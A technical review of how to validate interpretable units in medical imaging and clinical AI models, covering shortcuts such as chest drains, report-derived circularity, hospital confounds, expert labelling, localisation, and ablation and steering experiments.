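*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case similar to this example, in a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothoraces had one. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 0.77 is well above chance, the network probably wasn't just detecting drains, but it performed worst on untreated patients.

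The researchers also tried to find the problem without drain labels. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's activations and compared error rates. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. This grouping is useful when nobody has thought of the confounder yet, but a person still has to look at the images and recognise what the cases in each group have in common.

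Models trained on reports show the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that place X-rays and text in a common space. Five were better at detecting pneumothoraces with drains than those without. The sixth had detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset.

A small gap isn't necessarily reassuring, because it may result from poor labels. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, one of those six models. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But for patients without a pneumothorax, the drain labels came from another network, which found drains in 46% of them, and that seems far too many. In three of the five images the researchers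 inspected, the network also missed drains that they could see. With labels this poor, the share of patients who actually have drains may differ much less between the two groups than the labels indicate.

### ACT: good predictions, unrelated findings

A drain is at least a treatment for pneumothorax. Auditable CT phenotyping (ACT), which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, turned up links that are much harder to explain. The researchers trained a model on CT scans and their reports, and ACT describes each scan using the 376,194 observations extracted from those reports:

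1. It calculates the similarity $s_j$ between the scan and every observation $j$.
2. A separate text encoder has turned each observation into a list of 5,120 numbers, $\mathbf{e}_j$. ACT adds these lists up, weighted by similarity, and scales the sum $\sum_j s_j \mathbf{e}_j$ to length one.
3. For each diagnosis, a linear classifier learns a direction $\mathbf{w}$ that separates patients with the diagnosis from those without.
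4. ACT ranks the observations by how closely they point along $\mathbf{w}$, after subtracting the average observation.

Each $\mathbf{w}$ is a unit, named after its top observation. The diagnoses were 221 *phenotypes*, groups of related codes that hospitals assigned during the same visit as the scan. The test set had 2,612 scans of the lung arteries, a type of scan the image model was not trained on. The average AUROC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for classifiers built on CT-CLIP, an existing model.

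Only 97 different observations filled the 221 top positions. One phrase about calcification in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 phenotypes, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection, chronic pain and major depressive disorder. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15, including dependence on a ventilator or oxygen. Accurate classifiers had the same problem, with vascular calcification making up most of the top 25 observations for 26 of the 71 phenotypes with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Some units had sensible names, such as those for bronchiectasis (widened airways) and pneumonia.

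Part of the repetition could come from the text encoder, since a few phrases may lie close to many directions regardless of the patients' conditions. Repeating the analysis with shuffled diagnoses would show how large this effect is. The ranking also describes a direction in general and does not explain any one patient's prediction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the calcification phrase a candidate proxy rather than a demonstrated shortcut.

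The researchers then tested whether the classifiers needed the unrelated observations. Clinicians wrote rules for which observations counted as evidence for each phenotype, and at least one observation qualified for 86 of the 221 phenotypes. The researchers rebuilt each scan's description using only the permitted observations and trained new classifiers. The average AUROC over the 86 phenotypes was 0.751, compared with 0.741 using all observations. Performance improved for 55 phenotypes and declined for 31, although the typical classifier used only 1,744 observations, less than half a percent of the full set.

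This is good evidence that predictions need not get worse when clinicians choose the vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the new classifiers rely on the permitted findings. ACT computes all 1,744 similarities from the same 768 numbers that describe the scan, and the similarities can in principle preserve all the information in those numbers. If they do, a classifier could still detect calcification from the pattern of similarities to phrases about pleural effusion.

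A model's concept units can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Researchers call this *leakage*, and a match score may not reveal it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares two models that predict named concepts before making a decision. Only one model's concept units carried extra information, but the average concept AUROC was nearly the same for both, at 0.937 with the extra information and 0.939 without it.

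CLEAR, an earlier chest X-ray system with the same corresponding author as ACT, gained more from restriction. According to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* on CLEAR, the system's classifier for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) pointed mainly towards phrases about atelectasis, because the two labels often occurred together in the training data. Keeping only phrases about the mediastinum raised the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.784.

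Three radiologists also rated CLEAR's ten leading phrases for each of 13 findings. They rated 90% as relevant, 10% as real but non-specific, and none as artefacts. This doesn't rule out reliance on artefacts, because the phrases come from reports, and radiologists seldom write about a scanner's markings. If a classifier relied on such a marking, CLEAR would describe it with some other phrase. A valid clinical term can also be a shortcut. For widened mediastinum, the radiologists rated 80% of the leading phrases as non-specific.

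### Could calcification be a real risk marker?

Calcified arteries may indicate a higher risk of some of these diseases. *Subclinical cardiovascular disease and utility of coronary artery calcium score* summarises a study that followed 6,814 people for a median of about ten years. After adjustment for age, smoking and many other factors, each doubling of the coronary calcium score was associated with rates that were 10% higher for hip fracture, 7% higher for pneumonia and 6% higher for dementia. *Beyond the Heart*, a review of calcium scores and diseases outside the heart, also finds an association with osteoporosis. Neither paper lists urinary tract infection or depression among the main associations.

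If the link with osteoporosis holds in new patients, a hospital could reasonably use the ACT direction to choose people for a bone density test. But the link would not justify naming the direction "osteoporosis" or telling a doctor that the scan shows weak bones. A patient with fragile bones but no calcium in the arteries would get a falsely reassuring result. The direction also could not show whether treatment had strengthened the bones, because the arterial calcium would still be there.

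Age is a simpler explanation for many of the 20 phenotypes. Calcification, osteoporosis and urinary infections are all more common in older people, and ACT's classifiers, unlike the ten-year study, did not adjust for age. If adding the direction to a predictor based on age and sex doesn't improve the predictor, calling the direction a risk marker is an overstatement.

### Models trained on the same reports

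A unit can also agree with the reference reports partly because those reports have already shaped it, most often because the model learned from them during training. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) lists more than ten models of 3D CT scans whose image encoders learned from reports, or from sentences and labels that a language model had extracted from them.

Pedersen and colleagues explain that MedCLIP's training pushes the similarity between an image and a text towards a similarity calculated from UMLS. So when one of MedCLIP's units matches a UMLS concept, it does so partly because the training rewarded that match.

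Agreement on new patients still shows that the scan contains something that predicts the radiologist's words, and that a single unit captures much of it. It doesn't show that the model would have learned the clinical category on its own. Testing that requires a model that has never seen a report. Wesp and colleagues studied medical image models that they describe as self-supervised, meaning trained without explicit labels. Ten SAE features recovered 88% of the full activations' performance. Their data covered normal anatomy, so the same test still needs to be done for diseases.

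Using reports from another hospital helps, but the labels extracted from them can still share errors with the original labels. Wu and colleagues tested ACT's image model on scans from a second institution and used rules to extract the labels from its reports. They had tuned the rules for chest scans to agree with the automatic labels of one of the original datasets, so the new labels may repeat any systematic errors in those labels. Labels from radiologists who read the images without the reports would avoid this problem.

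### Units trained towards report concepts

Sometimes the unit being tested was itself trained on report concepts, as with HARP's features or a CAV built from report-derived labels. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) did this with 203,602 chest X-ray examinations from Munich. A language model divided each report into text about 19 concepts, and training matched a separate part of the image model's output to the text for each concept. On new patients from the same hospital, the model's average AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.717 for a similar model trained on whole reports.

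A match after such training shows that the information is in the images and that training can concentrate it in one unit. It doesn't show that the original model was organised this way, or that the unit learned the finding rather than something that usually appears with it, since either would satisfy the training. RadPRISM treats pneumothorax and chest drain as separate concepts, but the pneumothorax part could still respond to drains.

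Testing something that the training didn't reward, such as where the model's attention falls, avoids this problem. On X-rays from Stanford, RadPRISM detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.973. But its point of highest attention fell inside the area experts had marked in only 10% of pneumothorax cases, compared with 98% for an enlarged heart.

The 10% result for pneumothorax is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0 to 30%, and a thin rim of air is a difficult target. In a separate test, radiologists accepted 61% of RadPRISM's attention maps for pneumothorax. The 10% result therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, but it is a good reason to check whether it did.

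### Inputs that contain the report

If the model reads the report, as MAIRA-2 did when researchers analysed it, a unit can match the word "pneumothorax" without using the scan. In *Glyph*, Holland and colleagues combined features from scans, reports and laboratory results into one list for each patient. They also give separate results for each source, which avoids the problem, but a search of the combined list for the best match to a report concept would probably find a feature computed from the report.

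A high match then shows that the unit represents the meaning of the text, which is useful for searching reports. It doesn't show whether the unit also responds to the finding in the image. A text-only baseline measures how much agreement is possible without the image. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) applies such a baseline to models that outline lesions with the help of a caption. The captions were derived from the experts' outlines. A simple regression on the caption alone explained between 54% and 77% of the variation in lesion size on six of seven test sets, and shuffled captions explained none of it.

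Researchers can also swap inputs between patients. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) exchanged either the images or the texts of patients with opposite diagnoses and found that models often relied on the text and overlooked the image. To test a pneumothorax unit, researchers could pair a scan that shows a pneumothorax with the report of a patient who has none. If the unit's activation drops to its level for the second patient, it was responding to the text. The cleanest solution is to leave the report out of the input, if the model can work without it.

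### One text encoder for naming and judging

The last circular design uses the same encoder, which turns words into numbers, both to name the model's units and to score those names. If the encoder gives "pneumothorax" and "chest tube" nearly the same numbers, it may name a unit that responds to chest tubes "pneumothorax", and it will then score that name as close to the right answer.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses the model CLIP to name neurons in ordinary image models, gives an idea of how much scores can differ when the model that chose the names also scores them. In one test with known answers, the average similarity between the chosen and correct names was 0.91 with CLIP's own text encoder and 0.70 with an unrelated one. Not all of this gap is bias, because different encoders use different parts of the scale. But 58% of the names were exactly right, which is probably lower than a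 reader who saw only the 0.91 would guess.

The choice of text encoder also affects results when the encoder isn't used as a judge. CLEAR's developers tried four text encoders with the same set of phrases, and the average AUROC on 200 validation X-rays ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

Agreement within one encoder mostly shows that the encoder is consistent, so *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses one version of a model to explain neurons and another to test the explanations. Detection scoring on new patients, which compares a unit's name with its actual activations, is an even better check.

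### Wording, hospitals and authors

Reports differ in style as well as content, and the two are hard to separate. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (Li, Renner and colleagues, 2026) grouped 2,000 chest X-ray reports from Stanford by textual similarity. One group of 215 reports had unusually many pneumothoraces and effusions, and their wording focused on medical devices. A unit that responds to this style in a text-reading model would match pneumothorax quite well.

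A unit in a model that takes only images as input can still respond to image features that predict a report's wording. Suppose two hospitals each have 30 patients with a pneumothorax. Hospital A's template includes the line "No pneumothorax", so 400 of its other reports rule one out. Radiologists at hospital B mention a pneumothorax only when they see one. If researchers exclude reports that don't mention the finding, all 400 negatives come from A. A unit that is active for all scans from B's scanner and no others then has an AUROC of 0.75, even if pneumothorax is equally common at both hospitals.

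Templates also make some agreement easy. *ReportQA* (2026) describes report-writing models that rate most findings as absent even when given no image, apparently because real reports so often include routine statements that a finding is absent. Any score that credits correct statements of absence will therefore partly measure the model's familiarity with the template.

Models can easily identify the hospital an image came from. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which pneumonia classifiers identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays. In another study they cite, the AUROC of a hip fracture classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when the patients with and without fractures were matched on personal characteristics and hospital procedures. Microscope images have the same problem. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*,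 2025) tested ten models of tissue images and could predict the medical centre from their activations more accurately than the type of cancer.

The most direct way to find such units is to image the same sample in two different ways. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used images of 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each imaged under two protocols. They trained a classifier to identify the protocol from SAE features. Because the tissue was the same, the features the classifier relied on most had to reflect the preparation or scanning. Leaving those features out improved predictions of cancer relapse on images prepared or scanned in other ways.

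Chest X-rays seldom come in such pairs, so researchers usually have to compare patients within the same hospital and scanner type. To control for who wrote the report, they can calculate the AUROC separately for each radiologist's reports and average the results. This matters because one radiologist may read most of the intensive care X-rays, and a unit that responds to portable scanners would then match that person's favourite phrases. The average may have to leave out some radiologists because they will have too few positive reports for a separate score.

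### Clinicians who share the model's bias

All of these checks treat the radiologist's judgement as correct, but radiologists and models can make the same mistakes. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* compares commercial software with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. The radiologists identified 70% of the pneumothoraces in their reports, and the software identified the same percentage at its most sensitive setting.

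A unit's agreement with radiologists' reports depends on whether the unit and the radiologists miss the same cases. Suppose each finds 70 of 100 pneumothoraces. If they miss the same 30, the unit's recall against the reports is 1.00. If their misses are unrelated, the unit finds only 49 of the 70 reported cases, for a recall of 0.70. The unit's true recall is 0.70 either way, so the shared misses inflate the first figure.

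A model trained on reports is likely to share radiologists' mistakes, because training discourages it from detecting what they overlook. The shared mistakes can also be false positives. A radiologist who sees a drain may expect a pneumothorax and report a faint line as air, and the match score would then count a unit that responds to drains as agreeing with the report. If radiologists miss a disease more often in one group of patients, the match score does not penalize a unit with the same weakness.

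A second radiologist reading the same X-rays will probably miss many of the same cases. A CT scan taken at about the same time is a better reference for pneumothorax, since it can show small pockets of air that are invisible on an X-ray. But doctors order CT scans mainly for sicker patients, so the comparison would cover only some of the patients the model is used on.

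## Testing a matched unit beyond the reports

Splitting patients by chest drain can show that a pneumothorax unit does more than detect drains, but not that air is visible where the unit responds or that the model uses the unit. The tests below address those two questions and run roughly from easiest to hardest. Labelling a few hundred images takes radiologists some days, while editing a model's activations requires full access to the model and careful controls.

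### Labels from radiologists who see only the images

Two radiologists get the images in random order, without the reports, the unit's name or its activations. They mark findings and devices on a checklist, so they can't tell which finding the test is about. The images should include some that activate the unit weakly and some that don't activate it at all. The review of Glyph's feature I76 lacked such a comparison.

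In the earlier example of 1,000 studies, the unit was active in 120, and the reports affirmed a pneumothorax in 80 of those. Suppose the radiologists confirm all 80 and also find a pneumothorax in 25 of the other 40. The unit's precision rises from 0.67 to 0.88, and most of its apparent false alarms turn out to be cases that the reports left out. If the radiologists instead see drains but no pneumothorax in those 40, the unit probably detects drains.

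Recall also depends on the inactive studies, including the 860 in which the reports did not affirm a pneumothorax. If the radiologists read a random 200 of these and find four cases, the unit missed about 17 among all 860, in addition to the 20 that the reports affirmed. Its recall is then 105/142, or 0.74, instead of 0.80. Because the estimate rests on only four cases, the true number of extra misses could be from 5 to 43, which puts recall between about 0.62 and 0.81.

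This test gives direct evidence on whether the unit tracks the finding in the patient. It is a bad sign if precision or recall is low, or if the share of images with air does not rise with the unit's activation.

Published expert reviews tend to be looser than this. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a model that scores a chest X-ray for 17 clinical concepts and then predicts the disease from those scores. A radiologist listed the concepts in about 20 minutes, and a program searched MIMIC-CXR reports for them to create the training labels. The model's explanation for an image is the two concepts that score highest.

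A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored explanations from six methods on 60 X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy. The scale ran from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant).

- LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which highlight the image regions behind a prediction, mostly scored 0. They often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.
- CXR-LLaVA, which writes a report, did fairly well on healthy images but often missed signs of cancer, such as small nodules.
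- XCBs, which learns its concepts from reports without expert help, often scored 2 or 3 on cancer but named spurious findings in healthy patients.
- XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy image and on most of the cancers. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

The radiologist clearly found XpertXAI's output more sensible, but this is weak evidence about its units. Rafferty and colleagues don't describe any blinding, and a heat map is easy to tell from a list of concepts anyway. The radiologist judged explanations already on the screen, which is easier than labelling an image from scratch. For healthy images, XpertXAI has only one concept, "unremarkable", so a correct diagnosis may be enough for a top score. With one reader, the study also can't show how much another radiologist would have disagreed.

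### Whether the unit responds in the right place

If a unit has an activation for each patch of the image, researchers can check whether its strongest activations fall inside the area experts have outlined. This also helps show whether the unit tracks the finding in the patient. A pneumothorax unit that responds mainly to the heart, or to letters printed on the film, fails this check.

Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, ran such a test on Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, which has about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with boxes drawn by experts around masses and suspicious calcifications. Nakka trained one SAE with 16,384 features on the last image layer of a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to detect calcification. For each finding, he took the ten features with the highest average activation on images that contained it. He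 marked the top 5% of each feature's activation map, drew boxes around the marked areas and compared them with the experts' boxes.

A box counted as correct if its overlap with an expert's box was at least a quarter of the area the two covered together. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Finding | Version of Mammo-CLIP | Best of the ten features | Average of the ten | Features below 0.01 |
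|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | Fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Suspicious calcification | Original | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Mass | Fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Mass | Original | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

Fine-tuning improved the location scores although it used no boxes. However, three of the ten leading mass features in the fine-tuned model scored exactly zero. Judging by example images, Nakka describes the calcification features as well placed and the mass features as poorly placed, but the scores indicate the opposite. The scores are better evidence because they cover the whole test set rather than a few images.

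The scores may understate the match for small findings. If a cluster of calcifications covers 1% of the image and the marked 5% forms a single region around it, the overlap is at most 0.20, so even a perfectly placed feature fails. A simpler measure is how often the strongest activation falls inside the expert's box, compared with how often a random point in the breast would.

Ranking features by average activation also selects features that are active for everyone. Feature 15699 ranked near the top for calcification, but it responds to the background and is active whether or not a patient has calcifications. Ranking by AUROC would have excluded it.

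Location is less decisive for a pneumothorax. The end of a chest drain usually lies close to the air it removes, so a unit that detects drains could pass the location test. In deep layers, a patch's activation can also depend on distant parts of the image. A useful extra check is to cover the outlined area and see whether the activation falls, then repeat this with only the drain covered.

### Another hospital with another reporting style

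Researchers can keep the unit, the pooling method and the threshold fixed and repeat the match at a hospital where radiologists write differently. This mainly tests whether the unit matches what physicians write. If the match holds, it is also better evidence that the unit tracks something about the patients, because the first hospital's templates and scanner markings can no longer explain it. But a unit that detects chest drains instead of pneumothorax would still pass, because patients with pneumothorax often have drains at the second hospital too.

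Public data make this easier. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models on chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi, and the Valencia reports are in Spanish. MedGemma-4B answered 88% of yes-or-no questions correctly on the Boston images, 59% on the Valencia images and 57% on the Hanoi images. The questions differed between collections, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the images. A match score can also fall because the label extractor makes more mistakes on unfamiliar wording. A hand-labelled sample from the new hospital helps to separate those mistakes from a real drop in the match.

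The quantity researchers compare between sites also matters. In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 13,218 brain MRI scans from a North American study of Alzheimer's disease and applied it unchanged to 1,266 scans from an Australian one. They linked features to diagnoses and other clinical variables after adjusting for age, which is sensible because ageing and Alzheimer's both shrink the brain. Their main result is a correlation of 0.97 between the two studies, compared with 0.74 for a standard SAE.

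That figure describes how strongly each feature activates on average in each study. A feature that usually activates strongly at both sites raises it, whatever the feature means. The more relevant measure is the agreement between the features' clinical associations at the two sites, which Nerrise and colleagues also set out to measure. For a pneumothorax unit, the equivalent is its AUROC at the second hospital.

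Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, did measure this, using pathologists' labels instead of reports. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, and the researchers used outlines drawn by experts to name 69 of an SAE's 2,048 features after gland shapes. At a hospital whose data was not used to build the system, the 24 features for cribriform glands (a sieve-like pattern) together reached an AUROC of 0.85. The test set had only 21 patients, so the confidence interval is wide (0.72 to 0.98).

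They also graded scans of the same biopsies from three different scanners, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison. Agreement (weighted kappa) with the pathologist who had graded every slide was 0.80 on one scanner, 0.81 on another and 0.66 on the third. A unit can therefore fail at a new hospital just because the scanner is different.

The clearest failure is an AUROC that falls to the level of a predictor based on age, sex and scanner.

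### Removing and changing a unit

Finding out whether the model uses the unit takes an intervention. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution, and *steering* sets its activation to a chosen value. For an SAE feature $j$,

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{ablated}} = \mathbf{h} - z_j\mathbf{w}_j, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + (c - z_j)\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activations, $z_j$ the feature's activation, $\mathbf{w}_j$ its direction and $c$ the new value. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The *on-target* effect is the change in the output that the unit's name predicts, such as a lower probability of pneumothorax. Any other change is *off-target*.

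The formula also shows how a unit can predict a finding even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the next step in the network computes $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$. Ablation changes the result by $-z_j(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$, which is zero if $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ are at right angles. A unit with an AUROC of 0.95 could still have no effect on the output if no later computation depends on the direction $\mathbf{w}_j$.

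Zafeiriou and colleagues removed their named features before they reached the network that assigns Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which describe increasingly abnormal glands. Removing the features for a pattern eliminated 98% of the network's pattern 3 calls, 49% of its pattern 4 calls and 90% of its pattern 5 calls. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of other features that were active equally often. On a subset of 100 slides, removing these random sets changed the number of calls by −15% to +31%.

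This is good evidence that the network relies on these features, although the control features were matched for how often they were active but not for how strongly, so the named sets may have carried more of the signal. Removing the features for well-formed glands also had an off-target effect, raising pattern 4 calls by 52%, presumably because the network rated tissue as more severe without the evidence for the mildest pattern.

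### Three EEG models and the wrecking ball

The most systematic test of off-target effects in medicine is on EEG. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) studied SleepFM (3 layers), REVE (22 layers) and LaBraM (12 layers). They fine-tuned each model to tell normal from abnormal recordings, using EEGs from 3,036 people, of which 30% were abnormal. All three models reached an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.95. Replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.017, so the SAEs kept nearly all the information needed for this task.

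The concepts were abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. For each concept and layer, the researchers did the following.

1. They built a CAV for the target concept and ranked the SAE features by how closely their directions lined up with it.
2. They set the top-ranked features to their average in a comparison group, such as people with normal recordings. They began with a few features and ended with all of them.
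3. At each stage, they converted the result back into the model's activations and measured the AUROC of two linear classifiers, which they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. One detected the target concept and the other an off-target concept. The off-target concept was age when the target was abnormality, and abnormality in every other case.

Once all the features are fixed, every recording looks the same and both classifiers are at chance. What matters is which falls first. If $f$ is the fraction of features fixed so far, the score is

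$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{off-target}}(f) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = \Delta_{\text{ranked}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{random}}$ is the average result when the features are fixed in random order. Suppose that the off-target classifier averages 0.80 over the whole sweep and the target classifier 0.60, so $\Delta$ is 0.20. If the averages are 0.75 and 0.70 in random order, $\Delta_{\text{random}}$ is 0.05 and the excess selectivity $\tilde{\Delta}$ is 0.15. Without this correction, a concept that is simply easier to destroy would look selectively removable.

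The results fell into three regimes.

| Regime | Target classifier before editing | Excess selectivity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and steerable | High AUROC | High | Abnormality and age in SleepFM's layers 2 and 3; anti-seizure medication in LaBraM's last layer |
| Encoded but not steerable | High AUROC | Near zero | Abnormality in REVE |
| Weakly encoded | AUROC below 0.7 | Uninformative | Sex in all three models |

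REVE detects abnormal recordings about as well as the other models, but the method could not remove the concept of abnormality from it without also damaging the concept of age. The researchers call such edits "wrecking-ball" interventions, and they found the same problem with psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer and age in LaBraM's fourth. They also warn that changing a feature can cause a general collapse even when its match score suggests that it responds to only one concept.

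In another experiment, they translated edited activations back into brain-wave frequencies. When they set 164 of the 1,024 features (16%) in SleepFM's second layer to their normal averages, an abnormal adult EEG lost its excess of slow waves and regained its alpha peak, the rhythm of relaxed wakefulness. Some shift toward normal was inevitable, since setting every feature this way would reproduce the normal average exactly, but it is more interesting that so few features were enough.

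The two classifiers came from the researchers rather than the model, as did the predictor in CADENCE's ablation. The selectivity score therefore shows which information can be removed separately, but not what the model's own normal-or-abnormal output depends on. To test the pneumothorax unit this way, one could use chest drains as the off-target concept and also record the model's prediction. If the unit can't be removed without also losing the information about drains, the name "pneumothorax" is too specific.

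### Steering models that write or read reports

Steering studies usually aim to improve a model, but they also show how much else changes. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, studied RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, which write chest X-ray reports. They switched off about 500 SAE features per layer, one at a time, on 100 imaging studies and used GREEN, an automatic grader, to count errors in the resulting reports. They then steered the models by switching off features whose removal had reduced errors and doubling those whose removal had increased them. On 3,314 new imaging studies, a combined quality score rose by 5% for RadVLM, 7% for LLaVA-Rad and 17% for CheXOne, relative to each model's original score.

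Steering RadVLM had unwanted effects, as it did with MAIRA-2. It reduced missed findings by 654 but added 1,112 false findings, and total significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. GREEN still improved because it divides the correct findings by the sum of correct findings and errors. A report with two correct findings and four errors scores 0.33. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the score rises to 3/8, or 0.38. On a second public collection, with the same settings, total errors fell by 713, so the side effects depend on the patients and reports. Stronger steering made the reports incoherent.

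Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by their effects and deliberately gave them no clinical names, so their results are evidence about whether a model uses a unit, but not about what the unit means. Some individual effects may also be due to chance. Removing one feature reduced missed findings by 0.09 per report, or nine findings in 100 studies, but the researchers had picked that feature as an extreme case among hundreds.

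An intervention can also identify a unit that influences a diagnosis but shouldn't. Sadanandan and Behzadan studied 158 cases in which MedGemma-4B changed its answer about an X-ray after someone reworded the question. One SAE feature tracked the wording. Removing its contribution recovered 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average. Holding it at a fixed value made changed answers 31% less common but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

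### Fine-tuning without the suspect units

Researchers can also remove units during training and see whether the model gets better or worse. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) introduced one such method, CAST, for models that predict death within 30 days from hospital discharge notes. A language model described each SAE feature in three separate runs. If it classed a feature every time as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality, CAST subtracted that feature while the later layers learned the task.

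In one setting, with the language model ClinicalBERT, AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858 and F1 from 0.26 to 0.30. Across the eight main comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, AUROC improved significantly in four, and the predicted probabilities became more accurate in seven. F1 improved significantly in five at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but in none when each model used its own best threshold. Most of the gain in F1 therefore seems to come from better-scaled probabilities rather than better ranking of patients.

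In a control experiment, blocking artefact features improved performance, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made it worse. If the labels had been meaningless, blocking either group should have had a similar effect.

The names given to individual features are less reliable. Among the features that pushed predictions most strongly towards death, one responds to the phrase "abd: soft", a normal finding in an abdominal exam, and another to signs that a patient has improved. A third is labelled "COPD exacerbation" in the main results, but its example text is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", which looks like standard advice on when to call a doctor. The model may well use that feature, since sicker patients could get different instructions, but the name is wrong. No clinician checked the labels, and all the notes came from one hospital.

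### Why an intervention can mislead

If editing a unit changes the output, that doesn't always mean the model normally uses the unit. Editing can produce combinations of activations that never occur in real patients, and the output may change because the combination is unusual. Setting the unit to its value in a similar patient who lacks the finding is safer than multiplying it by ten. Random edits of the same size show how much the output changes under any disturbance.

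An unchanged diagnosis is also ambiguous, because several units may represent the same finding. Suppose four units each add 1.5 to the log-odds of pneumothorax, which would otherwise be −2. With all four active, the log-odds are 4 and the predicted probability is 98%. Removing any one unit lowers the probability only to 92%, so the diagnosis doesn't change, and a researcher might conclude that the unit is unimportant. Removing all four lowers the probability to 12%.

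A later part of a network can also compensate when an earlier part is removed. In the Gleason study, the half of the pattern 4 calls that survived must have depended on unnamed features, and removing the wording feature from MedGemma fully reversed only 15% of the changed answers. So it makes sense to remove units in groups as well as one at a time, and to treat a lack of effect from removing one unit as weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

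Removing a drain detector could also have a large effect, so researchers should repeat the ablation in patients with untreated pneumothoraces, where removing such a detector would change little.

| Test | Claim it addresses | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists label images without the report or the unit's name | The unit tracks the finding in the patient | Active images show a drain or something else, but no air |
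| Compare activations with outlined areas | The unit tracks the finding in the patient | The strongest activations fall inside the outline no more often than random points |
| Repeat the match at another hospital | The unit predicts what the physician wrote | AUROC falls to the level of age, sex and scanner |
| Ablate the unit, alone and in groups | The model uses the unit as evidence | The prediction changes no more than after random edits |
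| Steer the unit within its normal range | The model uses the unit as evidence | The named finding doesn't change, or unrelated findings change as much |
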